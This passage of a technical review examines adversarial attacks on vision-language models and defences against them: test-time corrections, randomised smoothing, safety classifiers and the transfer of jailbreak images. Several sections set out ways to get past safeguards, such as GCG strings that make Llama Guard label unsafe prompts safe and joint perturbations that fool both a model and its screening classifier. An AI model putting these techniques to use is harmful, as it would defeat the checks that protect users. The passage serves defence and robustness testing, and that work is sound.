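With w_i for the weight of version i, the third step reduces

$$\sum_{i=0}^{63} w_i\,H\!\left(p(f_i+V\alpha)\right),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

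where p_c is the probability of class c. The entropy H measures uncertainty. For two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. But it is also 0.33 for 0.1 and 0.9, so reducing it can make a wrong answer more confident. Jang and colleagues restrict the shift to a few directions to reduce this risk.

On eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16, plain CLIP averaged 61.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. T-VSS averaged 60.4% on clean images and 45.8% under the same attack. Most of the gain comes from the altered copies, since their weighted average reached 38.4% without any shift. Jang and colleagues also ran a control that many internal interventions lack, replacing the chosen directions in V with the same number of random ones. Accuracy was then 38.2%, so the choice of directions matters. The shift did not restore the clean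 embedding, and the average cosine similarity to it rose only from 0.347 to 0.374.

With CLIP ResNet-50, T-VSS took 0.383 seconds per image. Using eight versions instead of 64 reduced this to 0.046 seconds but lowered accuracy under attack on one dataset from 52.5% to 49.0%.

In these tests, the attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know about the correction. Jang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that computed gradients through both the random copies and the correction. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on Flower102 (flowers) and DTD (textures). R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image, and TTP adds optimised padding around the image.

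| CLIP model and defence | Flowers, attacker unaware | Flowers, adaptive attack | Textures, attacker unaware | Textures, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, R-TPT | 51.9 | 25.8 | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, TTP | 35.2 | 1.5 | 25.9 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50, T-VSS | 54.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16, R-TPT | 44.6 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16, TTP | 47.2 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16, T-VSS | 50.6 | 4.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 |

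Almost all the robustness disappeared on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 results are better, but the standard attack on that model used a budget of only 1/255 and seven steps. The adaptive attack also estimated each gradient from one random pass through the defence, so an attack that used more passes per gradient might reduce robustness further.

A stronger general-purpose attack cannot replace an adaptive one when testing a defence. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, lowered the accuracy of T-VSS on flowers only from 50.6% to 45.1%, whereas the adaptive attack lowered it to 4.0%.

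Comparisons with adversarial training also depend on which model the attack targets. Jang and colleagues report average accuracy under attack of 41.0% for T-VSS, 40.2% for FARE and 32.2% for TeCoA, all on CLIP ViT-B/32 at 4/255. Elsewhere they report 12.3% for TeCoA at the same budget and with the same clean accuracy. The 32.2% figure probably comes from perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP, which an adversarially trained encoder resists more easily than perturbations computed on itself. In the test where TeCoA averaged 12.3%, it scored 9.0% on flowers and 10.7% on textures, compared with 4.0% and 7.2% for T-VSS under the adaptive attack. This comparison is rough because the CLIP models differ, but it does not support the claim that run-time correction beats adversarial training.

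### When accuracy is higher under attack than without one

AGC is much faster than T-VSS because it computes no gradients. It makes 32 copies of the image with random changes of perspective and averages their embeddings into an "anchor", a. If z is the original embedding, θ the angle between z and a, and u the direction from z towards a, the corrected embedding is

$$\tilde z=\cos(\beta\theta)\,z+\sin(\beta\theta)\,u.$$

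With β = 1, the embedding moves exactly to the anchor. AGC sets β near 0.45 when the image looks clean and raises it to as much as 2.25, which moves the embedding well past the anchor, when the image looks attacked. An image looks attacked if its copies agree with one another but not with the original. The method takes 0.0091 seconds per image on an A100 processor, compared with 0.0057 for plain CLIP.

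Li and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-B/16 with their defence has an average accuracy of 91.4% under attack but only 60.7% on clean images. On satellite images, the figures are 97.7% and 36.0%. A defence that only removed perturbations could not score higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

The perturbation probably contains information about the correct label, because an untargeted attacker uses that label to compute it. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean image of a spaniel for a setter, with similarities of 0.30 for "spaniel" and 0.31 for "setter". The attack lowers "spaniel" to 0.10. A defence that pushes the embedding back past its original position may raise "spaniel" to 0.35, which makes the classification correct. This may also explain why another correction method, DBD, scored higher under attack (98.8%) than on clean images (90.4%) in results reported by Jang and colleagues.

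An attacker who knew about AGC could avoid leaving such a clue or use the correction to push the embedding towards a wrong class. Li and colleagues report no such attack, so the 91.4% is weak evidence of robustness.

### PDA: asking the question in several ways

Xu and colleagues' method, Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation (PDA), changes the question and leaves the image as it is. For the street photograph, a text-only language model would rewrite "Is anyone on the crossing?" in five ways, then split each version into three simpler questions, such as "Is there a crossing?", "Is there a person?" and "Is the person on the crossing?" LLaVA would answer all 15. The text model would combine each set of three answers into one, and the majority of the five results would be the final answer. The text model writes the questions without using the image, so a perturbation in the image can't influence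 them.

The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent, with PGD at 2/255.

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

PDA needs no access to the model's weights, but it is slow. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, it increased the time per answer from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. The fastest variant, which only rewords the question and takes a vote, took 5.5 seconds.

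Voting explains little of the improvement. If each of five answers to a yes-or-no question has a 45% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the majority is right only 41% of the time. An earlier method that votes on ten paraphrases scored 45.2% on VQAv2 under attack, hardly better than no defence. The simpler questions, or the text model's handling of the answers, seem to matter more. The text model could also be guessing likely answers without relying much on the image. Testing it with blank images would show how often this happens. On ImageNet-D, accuracy rose by 13 points even without an attack, so some of the gain there is unrelated to robustness.

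The text model can also lower accuracy. In one variant that used a small Llama model as the text model, the vision-language model Ovis2 scored 61.2% on VQAv2 under attack, compared with 88.0% with no defence.

The standard attacker in these tests had LLaVA's weights and the original question. Xu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks that averaged the loss over paraphrases, decompositions or both. PDA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 75% to 72%, 70% and 74%, respectively. They conclude that the defence still helps when the attacker knows about it.

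These attacks may not have been strong enough. The attack that averaged over both steps matched the real defence most closely, yet it did the least damage. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 under ordinary PGD lowered PDA's accuracy only from 75% to 72%, and accuracy that barely changes with the budget is a common sign of a poor search. Undefended LLaVA still scored 39% at 8/255, whereas the stronger search by Malik and colleagues reduced it to zero on the same benchmark.

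An attacker could also ignore the question and attack only the encoder, as Mei and colleagues do. If the patch vectors no longer contain information about the pedestrian, LLaVA can't recover it by answering 15 questions instead of one. PDA should therefore help most when the perturbation depends on one wording of the question.

### What randomised smoothing can certify

An attack experiment can prove that a defence fails, but not that it will withstand a better attack. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee of limited scope. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each one and takes the most common class. Xu and colleagues credit the basic guarantee to work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019. If one class has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

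$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and a perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 0.58. Moving all 338,688 colour values in LLaVA-1.5's input image by the usual limit of 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.0157 × √338,688, or about 9.1, which is far outside that radius. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.58 allows each value to move by only about 0.25/255.

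The operator also has to estimate p. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. Xu and colleagues measured 4.5 seconds per answer for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so 1,000 runs at that speed would take 75 minutes.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a smoothed model can have a valid certificate and still be wrong about the crossing. It also requires a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "safe" and "unsafe", and does not apply directly to free text. Randomised smoothing inspired PDA's design, but PDA varies the question instead of adding noise to the image, so the guarantee does not carry over.

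### Screening inputs and outputs

A screening classifier scores how likely the user's input or the model's reply is to be unsafe, and the operator blocks anything above a threshold. If the classifier writes its verdict as text, the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score. Each check requires running a second model.

Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then blocks 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might miss 5% and wrongly flag 6%, which would block five more harmful requests and 396 more harmless ones.

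A lower threshold also makes an attacker's task harder. If the classifier gives a harmful picture a 95% probability of being unsafe, and each step of 1/255 moves its log-odds by 0.59, as it moved the score in the linear example, the attacker needs a budget of 5/255 to bring the probability below a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 10% raises the required budget to 9/255.

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Meta's researchers attacked their own classifier. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to find text that makes a "safe" verdict more likely when added to the input, much as PGD uses them to alter pixels. Under this attack, the classifier labelled 72% of unsafe prompts safe when it checked only the user's prompt. When it checked replies and the attacker could alter only the prompt, it labelled 30% of unsafe replies safe, compared with 16% without an attack.

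When the string was in the reply, the share of misses rose to 75%. Putting it there is much harder in practice, because the attacker first has to get past the main model's refusals and then make it write out the string. Meta's researchers recommend checking both prompts and replies. They also suggest filtering out improbable text, since GCG strings usually look like gibberish. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could probably get around this filter.

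### Two safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of attacks and a screening classifier also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate for two safeguards with the same miss rate m is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

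With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, so 55 out of 1,000 attacks get through instead of 10. The second safeguard misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first.

A shared vision encoder could cause the main model and the screening classifier to fail on the same images. If both use the same CLIP encoder, they receive the same patch vectors for an image, so a perturbation that removes the signs of violence from those vectors hides the violence from both models. Sharing an encoder saves money, as does building the classifier from the same open model as the main model, but both choices make the classifier's check less independent.

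Separate encoders do not guarantee independent errors either. An attacker with the weights of both models can add their losses and search for one perturbation that produces both the harmful answer and the verdict "safe". The models' errors may therefore be much more correlated under attack than in the ordinary mistakes that developers measure. A classifier that reads only the text of the reply is harder to fool this way, because the perturbation can affect it only through the words the main model writes.

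In Xu and colleagues' results, combining two defences helped much less than it would have if their failures were independent. On VQAv2 under attack, 30% of answers were wrong with random augmentation alone, 25% with PDA alone, and 20% with both. If the failures were independent, and the combination worked whenever either defence did, 7.5% would have been wrong. Part of the gap arises because LLaVA with PDA gets about 13% of questions wrong even without an attack.

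## When attacks and robustness carry from one model to another

The evidence seems contradictory on whether a perturbation computed on an open surrogate model also works on other vision-language models. An image optimised to make one model answer harmful requests seldom has that effect on another, but an image optimised to resemble a different picture in embedding space often misleads other models.

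### Jailbreak images on more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most belong to Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in vision encoder, language model or training data. For each attack, the researchers optimised a single image to make harmful and useful answers likely across a whole set of harmful requests. With q_n for request n, y_n for the harmful answer and m for each attacked model, they minimised

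$$L(x) = -\sum_n\sum_m \log p_m(y_n\mid x,q_n).$$

Claude 3 Opus, a language model, scored how harmful and useful the resulting answers were.

An adversarial image always worked on the model it was optimised against, and optimising it took fewer than 500 steps whether or not the language model had safety training. The image had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and produced an image that worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

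Partial transfer appeared only between near copies. Four models had the same encoder, language model and initial connector weights, and differed only in extra training data. An image optimised on one raised the score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The attack was also weaker when the attacked model had gone through its training data three times instead of once, raising the score from 30% to about 40%. Attacking eight near copies together gave almost the maximum score on a ninth.

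The exception was a model with an extra first stage of training, on the connector alone. No image transferred to it, not even one optimised on eight near copies. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the connector is critical to transfer, because the extra stage amounts to starting the connector from different weights.

They also suggest that the attacker has too much freedom. A text attack with 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The search can therefore find an image that exploits quirks of the attacked models, and using eight models may not constrain it enough to prevent this.

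*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this idea. Its method restricts the image with transformations and regularisation, and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. The paper claims strong transfer and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to a single surrogate. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks optimised against eight models together also failed to transfer. The result is compatible with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, who explicitly did not claim that transferable attacks do not exist.

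### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a more general explanation. They argue that attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, can transfer between models, while attacks on one model's internal vectors transfer only if the other model arranges its vectors in a similar way.

Their theorem concerns two models that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output with weights w:

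$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x).$$

The second uses the same internal vectors after an invertible linear change of coordinates Q, such as a rotation, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\varphi(x)=Q^{-1}\varphi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w.$$

The two changes cancel, so both models always agree. If an attacker changes the input, the output changes by the same amount in both, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal state, the output changes by w·δ in the first model and by w·(Qδ) in the second. The attack has the same effect only if

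$$w\cdot(Q\delta)=w\cdot\delta.$$

Gupta and colleagues state the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ. Every possible δ transfers in full only if this holds, but a particular δ can meet the weaker condition by chance.

### Two models with different internal coordinates

Suppose two models answer "Yes" to the question about the crossing when their output is positive and "No" when it is negative. Model A represents the street photograph as (1, 2) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 1. Model B has the same space rotated 90 degrees, so it represents the photograph as (2, −1) and has weights (0, −1). Its output is also 1.

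An attacker with access to A's internal state adds (−2, 0) to it. The state becomes (−1, 2) and the output becomes −1, so A answers "No". Adding the same vector to B's state gives (0, −1), but B's output is still 1 because the vector is perpendicular to B's weights.

The attacker now alters the photograph so that A represents it as (−1, 2). The rotation takes this vector to (2, 1) in B, and B's output is also −1, so the attacker has fooled B without knowing anything about its coordinates.

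The internal attack's effect on B depends on the angle of rotation. At 60 degrees, B's output would fall by 1 instead of 2. At 180 degrees, it would rise by 2, which would strengthen the "Yes" answer.

In a space with H dimensions, a random rotation preserves a share R of the strongest attack's effect. R averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%, with an even chance that the effect is reversed. By the theorem's bound, the probability that R exceeds 10% in either direction is below 3 in a billion. The probability of substantial transfer falls exponentially with H. The harm falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√H, according to Gupta and colleagues' formula, although they describe this decline as exponential too.

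This is consistent with the refusal correction failing when researchers moved it between LLaVA and Pixtral, since the correction was a vector in one model's internal space. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. Real models also don't compute exactly the same function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that real attacks on inputs will transfer.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

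Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starts on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They optimised a single perturbation to make the classifier mistake 20 images of one class for another class. A perturbation applied to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones. One applied to the activations of an inner layer mostly failed on the other copies, though it occasionally worked at the earliest layer tested.

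The pixel result is weaker evidence of a shared vulnerability than it appears. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about 64/255 and the largest lets the attacker replace the whole image. A perturbation that draws a picture of the target class would transfer even between models with no vulnerability in common.

The language-model test used soft prompts, which are vectors the attacker places before the embeddings of the user's words. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 such vectors on each of eight models to produce harmful answers, then tried them on other models with the same vector length. They hardly ever worked on those models, but they transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between internal vectors was above 0.9 for these versions and below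 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was much less informative, reaching 0.99 for some of the independent models. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among one model's vectors with the pattern among another's. Rotating a model's vectors leaves its pattern unchanged, so CKA can't detect the kind of difference that blocks transfer in the theorem.

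Gupta and colleagues optimised a string of text on two Prismatic vision-language models and tested it on 14 others. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% and was generally higher when the target used the same language model. The choice of image encoder made little difference, but the test used no images, so the encoders had nothing to process.

In a further experiment, more relevant to images, the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer. In the abstract, the researchers attribute this to similar geometry after the connector, but they found no pair of models with similar image vectors at that point. Transfer may depend more on how the language model processes its input than on which vectors ordinary images produce. Two models built on the same language model could respond similarly to a given vector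 even if their connectors would never both produce it for the same picture.

### Reconciling the two findings

The theorem alone doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because pixels are also an input that every model receives in the same form. Gupta and colleagues still treat an image as a representation attack. They argue that the language model's real input is text and that the connector inserts image vectors into its internal activity. This is an analogy that depends on the connector. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (*Gradient-Based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, 2024) also found poor transfer in models without a separate connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that those models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test this.

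The role of the connector suggests how the opening contradiction could be resolved. Suppose two models have the same CLIP encoder but separately trained connectors. If an attacker makes the patch vectors of the street photograph match those of an empty street, both connectors receive vectors like those in their training data, which they have learned to convert into something the language model treats as an empty street. But a jailbreak image can produce patch vectors unlike those of any photograph. Training does little to constrain how connectors convert these vectors, so the two connectors may convert them very differently. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it.

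A universal jailbreak also has to make the model comply with many different requests, while a misleading image only has to change what the model reports. Gupta and colleagues note that the published image attacks that do transfer often aim for one chosen output, produce toxic text in general, or use meaningful content such as written words. They could not say which of these differences matters most.

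Malik and colleagues found that untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, transferred mainly between models with related encoders. They computed perturbations on versions of LLaVA with different encoders and the same language model. The perturbations transferred well among encoders derived from CLIP and between the two AdvXL encoders, but transfer between these groups was limited, and sharing a language model did little to help.

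### Attacks made on robust encoders

Adversarial training makes an encoder harder to attack directly, but it may also make one robust encoder a better surrogate for attacking another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by changing only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using ordinary CLIP and the robust encoders FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP.

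They ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on each version and fed the perturbed images to the others. The 500 questions came from VQAv2, and all four versions answered them correctly before the attack. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that became wrong, first for a budget of 4/255 and then for 16/255.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on Sim-CLIP |
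|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 / 39.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| FARE | 2.2 / 31.0 | 13.8 / 34.6 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 11.6 / 33.4 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 / 28.2 | 6.4 / 34.6 | 13.8 / 35.8 | 6.2 / 34.8 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4 / 29.8 | 11.8 / 32.6 | 6.0 / 23.8 | 12.8 / 33.2 |

At 4/255, perturbations made on CLIP had almost no effect on the robust encoders. Perturbations made on FARE or Sim-CLIP were 86–91% as successful against the other of the two as a direct attack. For transfer to or from TeCoA, the figure was 43–51%. One possible reason is that FARE and Sim-CLIP train without labels, while TeCoA trains on class labels.

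At 16/255, perturbations made on any robust encoder also damaged CLIP considerably. Wang and colleagues warn that a large perturbation can spoil an image for every model without exploiting a shared weakness. Size alone cannot explain these results, since perturbations made on CLIP had the same budget and changed fewer than 1% of the robust models' answers. But a perturbation made on a robust encoder may alter broad shapes that any model needs, so the results at the larger budget are weaker evidence of a weakness specific to robust encoders.

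### Why partial agreement can be enough

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared maps of each model's sensitivity. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value and recorded only whether it was positive, negative or close to zero. The robust encoders' maps had positive cosine similarity with one another but almost none with CLIP's.

A weakly aligned attack can fail at a small budget but succeed at a larger one. In the linear example, the aligned change at 4/255 lowered the score by 2.36, from 1.67 to −0.69. Suppose an attacker instead computes the change on a surrogate whose weights have the same size but signs that only partly agree with the target's, so that the cosine similarity is 0.2. The score then falls by 0.2 × 2.36, or 0.47, and the answer stays "Yes". At 16/255, the same partial agreement lowers the score by 1.89, which changes the answer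 to "No".

PGD follows the signs of the same gradients that the maps show, so models with similar maps should be vulnerable to similar perturbations almost by construction. The maps are therefore not independent evidence of a cause, and the agreement between them is still unexplained.

Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to robust training, but FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP all start from CLIP's weights, which could explain part of it. Malik and colleagues found limited transfer between CLIP-derived encoders and AdvXL, which suggests that robust training alone does not make all robust encoders share their weaknesses.

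Results on image classifiers give some support to the other view. Wang and colleagues tested four robust classifiers with different architectures. The classifiers' sensitivity maps were positively aligned, and perturbations at 4/255 transferred in 5.8% of cases on average. Direct attacks succeeded far more often, in 14–42% of cases, but an attack designed for transfer did about the same, at 5.9%. Architecture mattered less than robustness. Transfer between an ordinary and a robust version of the same ResNet-50 network was 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

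The absolute figures for LLaVA may also understate the danger. Quadrupling the budget raised the direct success rate against CLIP only from 35.0% to 39.6%, which suggests that the search was poor. The test also included only questions that all four versions answered correctly before the attack, which may have favoured easy ones.

### Purifiers that fail together

The strongest evidence of shared weaknesses comes from defences that clean an image before classification. Wang and colleagues placed eight such defences, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion models, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They attacked the classifier through a ninth defence, a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and averaged gradients over five random passes.

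At 4/255, perturbations computed without a purifier succeeded in an average of 16% of cases against the eight defences, compared with 79% for perturbations computed through the ninth defence. Against JPEG compression the rate rose from 19% to 82%, although the attacker never used JPEG in the search. Success also depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against DiffPure, a widely used diffusion defence, a perturbation computed through a simple blur succeeded in 7% of cases, compared with 64% for the diffusion surrogate.

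These rates apply when the attacker has the classifier's weights. An operator who hides both the purifier and the model behind it may be safer than the rates indicate. But choosing at random among several purifiers gives little protection if one perturbation gets past most of them.

### Testing a robust model with borrowed attacks

A developer who tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder on images perturbed against ordinary CLIP would find no errors caused by the attack on the 500 questions at 4/255. Images perturbed against Sim-CLIP would cause 59 errors, and a direct attack would cause 69. The first test would make the model look almost invulnerable because it used the wrong surrogate.

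A model can pass such a test without any adversarial training. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, which matches images with text as CLIP does, could recognise images perturbed against CLIP. The paper calls this "proxy adversarial robustness", but the result shows only that CLIP's perturbations did not transfer to ALIGN. An attacker with ALIGN's weights could search for perturbations that work against ALIGN.

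ALIGN's resistance can still be useful for training. In the same work, using ALIGN as a guide gave a version of CLIP some defence against attacks, but the result depended heavily on the guide. Using an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP instead improved results on the dataset used for fine-tuning but sharply reduced them on several others.

A sound test therefore computes the attack on the robust model itself, including any defence that runs with it. If the tester has no access to the weights, perturbations made on several robust encoders are a better substitute than those made on ordinary CLIP, but they still give only a lower limit on the model's vulnerability.

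It is unknown whether the pattern among robust encoders would hold if the surrogate and target had different connectors and language models. The LLaVA tests also covered only untargeted errors, so they do not show whether a jailbreak image made on one robust model would work on another. Encoders trained jointly with the language model, as in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, are another untested case.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests a broader set of targets. It computes perturbations on CLIP and tries them on commercial models and on open models with encoders both similar to and different from CLIP's. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims highly transferable attacks on frontier models, but transfer to a commercial model is little evidence that defences share weaknesses unless the developer discloses which defences the model uses.

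Most of the failed jailbreak transfers involved language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that internal representations become more alike as models grow. If that also holds for how models process images, attacks on internal representations could transfer more easily between large models than these experiments suggest.
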